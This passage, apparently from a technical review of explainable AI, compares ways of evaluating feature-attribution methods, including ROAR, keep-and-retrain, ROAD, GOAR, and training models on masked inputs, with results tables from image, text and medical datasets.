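In the other half of the experiment, called keep and retrain, the researchers kept the top-ranked pixels and replaced the rest. In this test, a good method keeps accuracy high. The Birdsnap results for both tests are below, with the SmoothGrad variants applied to plain gradients.

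| Ranking | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12% | 37.24% |
| Edge filter | 44.33% | 44.81% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 57.51% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30% | 62.64% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 62.59% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 64.64% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 55.32% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 55.03% |

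The methods rank very differently on the two tests. SmoothGrad has the worst score in the first column and the best in the second, while VarGrad drops from first place to behind all three basic methods. SmoothGrad's two scores are also oddly close. Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the bottom 10%, so the tenth of the image it ranked lowest was about as useful to a new network as the tenth it ranked highest.

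Hooker and colleagues preferred ROAR because it separates the methods more widely. The six attribution methods range from 9% to 65% in the table's first column but only from 55% to 65% in the second. They concluded that choosing pixels to keep is easier. A method has to identify nearly all the useful pixels to do well at ROAR, because the new network will learn from any that remain. The other test only requires it to identify enough of them.

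But a wide spread is a weak reason to trust one test over another that picks a different winner. An evaluator who wants to know whether a heatmap shows enough evidence for a decision might reasonably prefer the second column. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) argues that keep and retrain was dismissed too quickly, since ROAR's wide spread came partly from comparing methods whose scores can be negative with methods whose scores cannot.

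### What each outcome could mean

Hooker and colleagues concede that ROAR tests a new model, which has the same design as the one that produced the rankings but different weights. They think the results are still evidence about the original model, and they discuss what each possible outcome would mean.

If accuracy falls after retraining, Hooker et al. consider it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative to it. Pixels can be uninformative to a model because its design can't use the information they carry, such as a curved relationship given to a linear model. The retrained model has the same design and can't use that information either, so ROAR rightly gives no credit for finding it.

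Accuracy can also stay high because the same information is available elsewhere in the input. This is a bigger problem for ROAR. In the earlier example, model A computes $x_1$ from data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so a correct attribution method ranks $x_1$ first. But when the evaluator removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model uses $x_2$ and is as accurate as before, so $x_1$ appears to be worthless even though model A relied on it completely.

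The paper proposes testing several fractions and looking for a sudden fall when the last copy disappears. That may work for exact copies, as in the paper's artificial data. In a photograph, the copies are approximate and spread over many pixels, so there may be no sudden fall.

Redundancy can even make a random ranking score better than the correct one. Suppose the data for model A also include a noise feature, $x_3$. The correct ranking puts $x_1$ first and leaves $x_2$ and $x_3$ tied, because model A ignores both. A random ranking might remove $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, which would make accuracy collapse sooner than a correct ranking that removed $x_3$ second.

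Hooker and colleagues describe this problem for decision stumps, very simple models that use only some of their inputs. They suggest blanking out the ignored inputs before retraining, or recomputing the attributions after each round. Recomputing would have taken too much computation in their experiment, and they say deep networks don't need it because every input can contribute to the output. But an input that can contribute may not do so, and Cai and colleagues point out that a trained model isn't guaranteed to use all the relevant features, let alone in proportion to their usefulness.

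### Cost

The evaluator has to compute attributions for the whole training set and then train the new models, whereas an ordinary deletion test needs only test images. On ImageNet, applying SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients takes 15 × 25 = 375 gradient computations per image, or about 500 million in total, before retraining starts.

Each attribution method also removes different pixels and so needs its own retrained models. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, object to the computation this requires and instead fine-tune a single model on randomly masked inputs, which they use to compare all the methods. Cai and colleagues keep the method-specific data but adjust only the network's final layer, using a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training time, which makes the test about 100 times faster. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in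 Regression Models*, call the retraining ROAR's obvious downside, although they ran a ROAR analysis themselves.

### Recent use

Despite the computation that retraining requires, researchers soon began to use ROAR to evaluate new attribution methods. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran it alongside tests that don't retrain the model. They remarked that methods with strong theoretical foundations, such as Integrated Gradients, score relatively low on removal tests of this kind.

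Later studies have reproduced that result, but researchers disagree about what it means. Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from three smaller image collections and retrained. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal on all three. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks scored 97.02% after removal by Integrated Gradients and 78.62% after random removal, against 99.04% on clean images. On STL10, a set of photographs, Integrated Gradients was almost level with random removal, at 60.66% against 60.19%. The original finding clearly doesn't depend on ResNet-50 or ImageNet. But Cai and colleagues blame ROAR rather than the attribution methods, mainly because pixels with negative scores stay in the image and can indicate the correct class.

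Reviewers' opinions of ROAR are mixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* rates it as one of the more defensible tests of whether an attribution reflects the model, because it controls for the change in distribution, but adds that the computation it requires has kept it to small experiments. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that leaked information makes its results inconsistent, since the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the evaluation methods from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

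*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a typical recent case. Kim and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on ImageNet but ran ROAR only on the much smaller CIFAR-10. When they removed half the pixels according to their new method and retrained, accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than for any rival method. Cai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks still scored 63% with a random 90% of the pixels missing, though the two setups differ. Kim and colleagues also checked whether their heatmaps fell on the labeled object, which requires no removal. This second kind of evidence is useful because ROAR and keep and retrain can give opposite rankings.

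ROAR can also fail to separate methods. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applied it to two tables of personal data, one for predicting income and one for predicting credit card default. Katakam averaged each method's scores over all the people in the training data and removed the same top-ranked columns for everyone, whereas Hooker and colleagues removed different pixels from each image. The five methods almost tied. On the income data, accuracy averaged over removals of up to half the columns ranged from 78.8% to 80.1% across methods, compared with 81.5% with nothing removed.

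Katakam's own method came last on the income data, although it had done best on most measures on artificial data with known answers. Katakam argues that this is because ROAR measures which features matter overall, not whether the explanation of a single prediction is right. That is true of this version of the test, but there may be another reason. Removing the top-ranked columns reduced accuracy only slightly whichever method chose them, probably because census columns such as marital status and "relationship" contain much of the same information.

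## Whether a retrained model still tests the original

Retraining removes the distribution shift, but the new network may use evidence that the original did not use. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR mainly as an indicator of whether an attribution method has found the key features of the dataset, rather than those of one model.

According to Cai and colleagues, ROAR assumes that removing the top-ranked features should leave almost no information about the label. A correct explanation can pass this test only if the original model used every informative feature, which training doesn't guarantee. Information can also stay in the edited images for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

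### Reading the label from the mask

Suppose all the cat photos in a dataset have a logo on the left edge and all the dog photos have one on the right edge. The photos are too blurry to show the animal, so a classifier learns to use the logos. An attribution method correctly ranks the left edge highest for cats and the right edge highest for dogs. ROAR then paints the top-ranked edge of each photo grey and trains a new classifier on the edited photos. The new classifier can tell cats from dogs with 100% accuracy by which edge is grey, so ROAR gives the attribution method the worst possible score even though it explained the original classifier perfectly.

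In the keep-and-retrain test, the same leak gives bad explanations high scores. A method could arbitrarily rank the top edge lowest for every cat and the bottom edge lowest for every dog. The new classifier would again predict the label from the position of the grey strip, and in this test high accuracy counts in the method's favor.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak using mutual information. $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ is the image after filling, then

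$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a new model can be. The first term on the right is the information the image adds once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once the image is known, and it is large only if the fill hides the mask.

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the class label carries one bit of information. In the logo example, the terms add up to 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which allows perfect accuracy. If the fill hid the replaced edges completely, the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The new classifier would then be right half the time, and the method would be scored correctly.

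Rong and colleagues found that real masks reveal a great deal about an image's class. They trained a network on masks from CIFAR-10 photos, without the pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full photos. This makes sense because a mask that follows a horse's outline shows the shape of a horse. A second network identified the pixels with the fixed replacement value almost perfectly, so a retrained model can easily recover the mask.

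A defender of ROAR can reply that the leak can only help the new model, so it can hide a fall in accuracy but can't create one. On this view, a steep fall is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered. However, this doesn't make comparisons between attribution methods reliable, since one method's masks may leak more than another's.

### ROAD

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the mask harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors (1/6 for each direct neighbor and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. Where neighboring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together.

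The researchers ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 by removing the highest-scoring pixels first, and again by removing the lowest-scoring first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed replacement value and retraining, and 0.61 with the blended fill. With the fixed value, the SmoothGrad variant of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four variants when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and best when they were removed last. With the blended fill, it ranked best in both orders.

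The blended fill also made retraining less important. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the top-ranked pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when they were removed last. Rong and colleagues therefore left retraining out of ROAD, so it tests the original model. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

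But similar rankings don't mean that the original and retrained networks behave alike. When the researchers removed the 10% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, the original network was less accurate than a retrained one by 31 points with the fixed fill but only 2 points with the blended fill. With 90% of the pixels removed, the gap was 36 points even with the blended fill (25% against 60%), so the distribution shift had clearly returned.

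The gain in consistency was also less reliable on Food-101, which has larger photos. There, the blended fill made the two removal orders agree more when the model was retrained, but slightly less when it wasn't, as in ROAD. Consistency is only indirect evidence of accuracy, since two tests can agree because they share a bias.

Cai and colleagues instead object that Integrated Gradients scores pixels relative to a baseline such as black, so a test that fills in removed pixels with neighboring colors measures the effect of a different change.

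### Features with negative scores

Cai and colleagues criticize ROAR mainly for what they call the sign problem. Features that count against the predicted class get negative scores, so ROAR does not remove them.

Handwritten 1s and 7s both contain a long downward stroke. When a method explains a 7, the stroke is evidence for a 1, so it gets a negative score and is kept. When the method explains a 1, the same stroke gets a high score and is removed. The stroke did not help tell the two digits apart before the removal, but now only the 7s contain it, so a new model can use it to recognize a 7. Cai and colleagues prove that shared features can become more informative in this way, and show an edited 7 whose remaining pixels form a 1.

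A feature can even get a negative importance score when it supports the right class, because classifiers turn raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" are the only classes and start with equal raw scores, and pointed ears add 1 to the score for dog and 2 to the score for wolf. The probability of dog falls from 50% to 27%, so the ears get a negative importance score for dog. ROAR therefore leaves them in, although they are still useful for recognizing dogs.

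The researchers tried three changes. They ranked features by magnitude, ignoring the sign. They kept the top features instead of removing them. They retrained only the classification head, the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. The table shows accuracy with 90% of the pixels replaced, first for Integrated Gradients and then for a random ranking.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 |
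|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better) | 97.0% / 78.6% | 79.5% / 63.3% | 60.7% / 60.2% |
| Keep top pixels, retrain everything (higher is better) | 99.0% / 78.6% | 83.9% / 63.3% | 72.0% / 60.2% |
| Keep top pixels, retrain the head (higher is better) | 96.5% / 32.9% | 31.6% / 19.1% | 36.3% / 15.3% |
| Remove by magnitude, retrain the head (lower is better) | 11.4% / 32.9% | 19.7% / 19.1% | 13.2% / 15.3% |

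Keeping the top pixels makes the biggest difference. In every column, Integrated Gradients does worse than a random ranking in the first row and better in the next two. Cai and colleagues call the method in the second row KEAR (keep and retrain). KAFT (keep and fine-tune) updates the existing network instead of training a new one, and KAFT-C, in the third row, updates only the head.

Ranking by magnitude is less successful. It works very well on MNIST, where accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. But on CIFAR-10, with 90% of the pixels removed, Integrated Gradients and the two other methods tested are all slightly worse than random.

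Defenders of ROAR could adopt the magnitude ranking, and some of the original results suggest how much that would help. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients, which removes their sign, the resulting ranking did only slightly better than a random one unless they also averaged over noisy copies of the image. So the sign problem may explain why basic methods did worse than random, but it can't explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did so much better than the other methods.

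Retraining only the head keeps the test closer to the original model. Suppose model A, which computes $x_1$ from data where $x_1 = x_2$, is a network whose earlier layers pass only $x_1$ to the head. If $x_1$ were removed, a fully retrained network would switch to $x_2$, but a new head couldn't, so accuracy would rightly fall to 50%. However, the earlier layers still haven't learned to handle damaged images. On CIFAR-10 with a random 90% of the pixels missing, accuracy was 63% after full retraining but only 19% with a new head. Much of that gap is probably due to distribution shift.

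Cai and colleagues defend their tests partly on the ground that Integrated Gradients ranks first, as theory predicts. This is a weak argument if the tests are supposed to check the theory. But the tests don't always favor Integrated Gradients. On SwinT, a transformer-based image classifier, it did no better than random whether the researchers kept the top pixels or removed them.

### Blurring the explanation improves the score

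Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, criticize ROAR using the data processing inequality. This theorem holds that processing a message can't add information about its source. Let $A$ be an attribution map, $X$ the image, and $Z$ the trained model together with the attribution method. If $k$ is an operation such as blurring, which uses only the map, then

$$I(Z;k(A)\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

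A blurred map therefore can't contain more information about the model than the sharp one. If blurring improves the ROAR score, the improvement must come from something else.

They prove that this can happen, using an image of two pixels, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each 0 or 1 at random. The label equals $X_1$. Half the attribution maps rank $X_1$ first and half rank $X_2$ first, depending on $Z$. After the top pixel is removed, the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks $X_1$ first, accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better ROAR score, although the maps no longer depend on the model. One could object that whoever chose this replacement must have known which pixel determined the label. Blurring requires no such knowledge, so the experiments with it are more convincing.

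The researchers blurred attribution maps for images from three collections, testing 81 combinations of collection, map and fraction removed. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them, and max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby, improved it in 74. For ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76, so hiding the mask doesn't solve this problem. Some of the differences counted were small. Neither technique had a clear effect on Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions and so produces smooth maps to begin with. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that smoothing their own method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of two methods with smoother maps.

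The likely cause is the shape of the removed area. On a collection of bird photos, networks retrained without a random half of the pixels were 71% accurate, but only 28% accurate when the missing half was a single random rectangle. Neither choice uses any information about the model, but scattered pixels leave a rough copy of the bird, while a rectangle can cover it completely. Across the unprocessed maps, a simple measure of blurriness accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the collection and the fraction removed. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared may have done so well on ROAR because both appeared to remove whole objects.

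The theorem doesn't show that a blurred map is a worse explanation. Blurring might correct a noisy ranking, just as averaging several noisy thermometer readings discards information but usually gives a better estimate of the temperature. The result for the random rectangle is harder to dismiss. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the usual standard for passing ROAR as a substantially larger fall than random removal produces, and a fair comparison would use random holes of a similar shape. Song and colleagues recommend reporting blurriness alongside the score, and say they don't want to discourage the use of ROAR.

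### Shifting the image instead of erasing pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to erasing pixels at all. A pixel keeps all its information until it is erased, so accuracy may not fall until every useful pixel is gone. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel, 2 in the second, and barely in the third. One method scores the pixels (1, 2, 0) and another scores them (2, 1, 0). The first method is right, but the two tie because a model can still tell the images apart until the first two pixels are both erased.

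GOAR treats the scores as a direction and subtracts them from the image. This can leave unnatural patterns that reveal the class, so the researchers add noise and then make the image look natural again with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise. They then retrain the classifier and, as the shift grows, count the images it has misclassified at least once. Without the diffusion step, every attribution method scored worse than random under GOAR, as often happens under ROAR.

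The researchers compared GOAR with ROAR and ROAD on artificial data with 64 features, all centered on 1 in one class and on −1 in the other. The correct attribution weighted every feature equally, and the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to it. GOAR gave worse scores to the noisier attributions, while ROAR and ROAD couldn't distinguish them.

That failure is less serious than it looks. At this data's noise level, any single feature identifies the class about 97% of the time, so accuracy stays high until nearly all the features are removed. All 64 features also matter equally, so no order of removal is better than another, and a test of rankings should give a tie. Park and colleagues accept that erasing pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank them, but maintain that it misses differences between useful pixels.

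GOAR also depends on the diffusion model, which can fail to repair some of the patterns the subtraction leaves behind. Cai and colleagues are wary of generative models in evaluation for the related reason that the evaluator no longer controls exactly what changes.

### Tests with known answers

The best way to settle these disputes would be to run the tests on models whose important features are known. Planting useful features in the training data isn't enough, because a model may not use all of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects at the center and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data while using only the objects at the edge.

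The researchers therefore set a network's weights by hand. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it identifies the most common color in an image by counting pixels of certain colors. Every pixel of those colors matters equally and the background doesn't matter, so the correct attribution is known exactly. The researchers could also add a fault that makes the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colors, as trained networks often do. They ranked attribution methods by how closely each matched the correct attribution, then measured how well this ranking correlated with the rankings from three tests that don't retrain. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were the same.

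| Test without retraining | Fault absent | Fault present |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N checks whether the change in output after removing a set of pixels matches their scores. The fault makes all three tests worse, and it makes insertion useless. This supports the original case for ROAR. But deletion and insertion are far from perfect even without the fault, so fixing the distribution shift wouldn't be enough. The comparison doesn't include ROAR. The right answer is known only because the weights were set by hand, and retraining would overwrite them.

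Park and colleagues tested ROAR against known answers, using simple models such as logistic regression, whose coefficients show which features they use. They measured how far each attribution method's top features overlapped with the model's, and checked whether methods with more overlap scored better on ROAR and on GOAR. The correlation between overlap and score was 0.97 for GOAR and −0.75 for ROAR on census data, and 0.95 and −0.63 on credit data. ROAR therefore tended to give worse explanations better scores.

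Redundancy between columns could explain a weak correlation, but it is unlikely to explain such a negative one. The sign problem may have contributed, because Park and colleagues removed the highest values first rather than the largest magnitudes. GOAR also had a weakness on the census data, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether the methods got the signs of the top features right.

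A third approach is to deliberately degrade a good explanation. Zheng and colleagues added six increasing levels of noise to attribution maps, so they knew the correct order of the maps without knowing the model's features. The table shows how well each test recovered that order, where 1 is perfect and −1 is fully reversed. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photos.

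| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove top pixels, original model | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Remove top pixels, retrained model | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Keep top pixels, either model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Retraining didn't reliably improve the removal test, and with Grad-CAM it nearly reversed the correct order on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues suspect leakage through the mask and possibly poor convergence. The test that keeps the top pixels worked perfectly with or without retraining, which supports Cai and colleagues' preference for it. But removal did better on sensor data for detecting boiler faults, where the removal tests scored 0.98 without retraining and 0.99 with it, while the keeping tests scored 0.22 and 0.36.

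### What a retraining result says about the original model

A steep fall in accuracy does show that the original model uses at least some of the removed features, provided that the retraining went well. Suppose the original is 95% accurate, and a new model of the same design reaches only 60% without the removed features. If the original had been getting its answers from the remaining features alone, the new model could have learned to do the same.

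This conclusion doesn't identify which of the removed features the original uses, and it is weak when the evaluator removes most of the input. Hooker and colleagues' bird classifiers fell to 9% accuracy without the 90% of pixels that VarGrad ranked highest, but nobody doubted that the original network used something in that much of the photo. The same drop after removing only 10% of the pixels would have been much more informative.

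If accuracy stays high, the evaluator learns only that some model can predict well from the remaining features and the mask. For text, *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses redundancy with Recursive ROAR, which ranks the remaining words again after each round, as Hooker and colleagues had suggested for very simple models. With model A, the second ranking would put $x_2$ first, and removing it would make accuracy collapse. This would show that the two features were redundant rather than useless. But the second ranking describes the retrained model, so it still wouldn't show which feature the original used.

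A better ROAR score is evidence for one attribution method over another only if both treat negative scores the same way and their masks are similar in shape and equally hard to detect. Even then, the better-scoring method may have found more of the information needed for the task without explaining the original model any better. To check whether it does, the evaluator has to run the original model on the edited inputs, which brings back the distribution shift unless that model's training included inputs with missing parts.

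## Models trained to accept missing parts

A model that can already handle inputs with missing parts doesn't need to be retrained before a deletion test. ROAR trains separate models after the original one, but some researchers want to build this ability into the model that people will use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) make the strongest case for this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, arguing that people should use, explain and evaluate the same model, because otherwise the test results may apply only to a model that nobody deploys.

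### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when models lack the ability to accept missing parts. They use the term missingness bias for one kind of artifact, the errors a model makes because of the replacement values rather than the loss of information.

"Missingness Bias in Computer Vision" describes an experiment on 10,000 ImageNet photos, each divided into 196 squares, in which more and more of the squares were blacked out. When a random half of the squares were black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. "Crossword puzzle" is an understandable answer for a photo covered in black squares, but it comes from the squares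 rather than from what is left of the flatworm.

The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least salient squares first, which tend to be background. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions had little to do with the image. Filling the squares with the average color or random colors gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognize a completely blurred object, so blurring doesn't fully remove the object.

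The bias also affects explanations. LIME, a popular attribution method, repeatedly removes random parts of an image and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which parts remain. Each part's weight in the linear model is its importance score. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on each image with each of eight colors for the missing squares, using 1,000 altered versions per run, and compared the top-ranked squares for all 28 pairs of colors. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random rankings would.

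They then removed the top-ranked squares and counted how many predictions changed, using four rankings: LIME's for the ResNet itself, LIME's for a second ResNet trained from a different random start, LIME's for a network of another design, and a random one. All four changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish LIME's explanation of this network from a random ranking.

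### Dropping tokens

A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every pixel. A vision transformer can process an image with parts missing. It first cuts the image into squares and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so an evaluator can remove a square by deleting its token after this first step, without supplying a replacement value. The remaining tokens keep their original positions.

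With dropped tokens, the transformer's predictions stayed spread evenly over the classes, and most did not change even when large parts of the image were missing. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as sea slug instead of flatworm. LIME's explanations of the transformer also passed the test that its explanations of the ResNet had failed. Removing the squares that LIME ranked highest for this transformer changed the most predictions, followed by removing those it ranked highest for a second transformer with a different random start. Removing squares by the ResNet's ranking or a random ranking changed few predictions.

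Jain and colleagues also point out that the transformer's explanations agree perfectly across the eight colors. The explanations must agree because dropping tokens involves no color, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

The comparison changes both the type of network and the way squares are removed. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues blacked out squares for the transformer as well. It still did much better than the ResNet, though not as well as with dropped tokens. Balasubramanian (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, cites earlier findings that vision transformers can keep up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with a random 80% of the input blacked out. So a good part of the improvement comes from the transformer being less affected by blacked-out input.

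A transformer trained only on complete images has never processed a shortened set of tokens, so dropping tokens is off-distribution too. To check whether this matters, Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with a random half of the squares missing. The retrained ResNet handled missing squares very differently from the original, and LIME's explanations of it now passed the test. The retrained transformer behaved much like the original. This is good evidence that the original transformer tolerates missing tokens on ImageNet, but it doesn't guarantee the same for other data.

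Later researchers have relied on this result. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, drop each of a photo's 196 tokens in turn to test whether a classifier relies on watermarks or backgrounds instead of the labeled object. Their own check for missingness bias consists of eight example photos. They also compared their method with one that adds noise to either the object or its surroundings. The two methods agreed on whether the surroundings mattered more for 59.5 to 79.5% of 4,375 photos, depending on the model and the scoring. Two methods that chose at random would agree half the time, so the low end of that range is weak support. Noise also introduces artifacts, so the disagreements don't show which method was wrong.

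### Social misalignment

In text, the equivalent of the black square is the placeholder token. Hase and colleagues object to placeholders the model wasn't trained on because people who read that a word was important to a prediction expect this to reflect what the model learned about that word from its data, not its random initial weights or its designer's choices.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term from earlier work for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

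The random start affects a model's predictions on ordinary inputs too, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, but on those inputs the data also constrain the model. Telling people what the scores measure would be honest, but it wouldn't make scores that partly reflect the random start any more useful.

### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues address this problem by adding masked inputs to the training data. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. The label may seem wrong for some copies, because removing "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. They reply that the model learns to make the best guess from the remaining words, given that others are missing.

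To see how much this helps, they randomly removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens from test texts and measured accuracy on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For ordinary models, accuracy depended a lot on what replaced the missing tokens. Using the placeholder or making the network ignore the missing positions worked best. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points lower. That comparison is a little unfair, because the other methods used a majority vote over ten random masks per text, while the word-filling method, which is slow, used only one.

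In a further test with BERT on the sentence task, training on masked inputs improved accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacement values. But accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets, ranging from a gain of 0.1 to a loss of 1.5.

The training also changed which explanations scored best. Hase and colleagues measured how far a model's confidence fell when it received only the words that an explanation selected, with a smaller fall being better. On the sentence task, the confidence of ordinary models fell by 20.0 points with words from LIME and 11.9 with words from Anchors, another method. For models trained on masked inputs, it fell by 27.1 points with LIME and 31.0 with Anchors, so LIME now did better. Most methods scored worse on the models trained on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues think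 this is because strange inputs make it easy to push a model's confidence to an extreme, so the better scores on ordinary models were partly an artifact.

Explanations don't hide words at random, so the masks they produce still differ from those used in training. Training on the explanations' masks instead could take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. Hase and colleagues tried this only to a limited extent and found the resulting models less robust. They also can't guarantee that their training removes all influence of the model's random initialization.

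Madsen and colleagues refined the training method by leaving half of each batch complete and, for each text in the other half, hiding a random share of the words between 0 and 100%. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy, although training took about twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two sets of reasoning puzzles.

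Two tests checked whether masked texts had become familiar to the new models. The first hid every word, in which case a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. The new models met this standard, but ordinary models did worse. The second was a statistical test that compared the networks' activations on texts masked by each attribution method with their activations on randomly masked texts. Only the new models passed consistently. Passing means only that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove that the masked texts were familiar.

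With this model, Madsen and colleagues could compare attribution methods with little computation. On film reviews, they hid words in the order each method ranked them and measured how much further performance fell, on average, than when they hid random words. The gap was 12 points for gradients and 52 for leave-one-out, which hides one word at a time and records the change. They attribute the success of methods like leave-one-out to the model's training on masked text. But most of leave-one-out's lead came from separating words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. When it ranked words only by the size of the change, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, the gap fell to 17 points.

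### What the training changes

Training on random masks avoids the leak that affects ROAR, because the shape of a random mask contains no information about the label.

The training also takes a side in the dispute over Shapley values. If $Y$ is the right answer and $x_S$ the visible part of the input, the model that minimizes squared error on randomly masked data outputs

$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X_S = x_S\,]$$

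The conditional version uses this average, so in the data where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the Shapley values for the case $(1,1)$ are again $(0.25, 0.25)$.

That result holds no matter how the model treats complete inputs. For example, the model might use only $x_1$ when it is present and turn to $x_2$ only when $x_1$ is missing. Hiding $x_1$ would then leave the output unchanged, even though every prediction on a complete input depended on $x_1$. An evaluator could detect this by testing the unnatural input $(0,1)$, but not by masking. So using one model for both masked and complete inputs doesn't ensure that it handles them in the same way.

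A more practical limit is that someone has to choose this training before the model goes into use. An auditor who receives a finished model can't add masked training without producing a different model, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. Similar accuracy wouldn't show that the two models work alike, since D'Amour and colleagues' models also tied on the standard test but behaved differently on other tests. Madsen and colleagues' method also relies on language models originally trained with some words hidden. The models behind most chatbots learn to predict the next word instead, and Madsen and colleagues leave those to future work.

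### Correcting the outputs instead

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model alone and correct its outputs. One of their examples is a classifier that recognizes a tumor in a complete brain scan but answers "healthy" when irrelevant areas are black, although the tumor is still visible. Their method, MCal, takes the classifier's raw class scores $z$ for a masked input and computes

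$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

For $m$ classes, $W$ is an $m \times m$ table of numbers and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers, so a classifier with four classes needs 20 numbers. MCal fits these numbers to make the corrected output for each masked input match the class the same model predicted for the complete input. Any local optimum of the fitting problem is also a global one, and fitting took a few seconds in the researchers' timing runs. With many classes, there are too many numbers to fit reliably, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need about a million.

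Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by how far masking shifts the frequencies of the predicted classes. If $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked ones, then the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

which is zero when the shares are equal. They tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of patient records. These are the results for one image dataset and one set of records.

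| Method | Chest X-rays | Breast cancer records |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Average values as replacement | 0.097 | 0.144 |
| Model's own way of ignoring missing parts | 0.150 | 0.213 |
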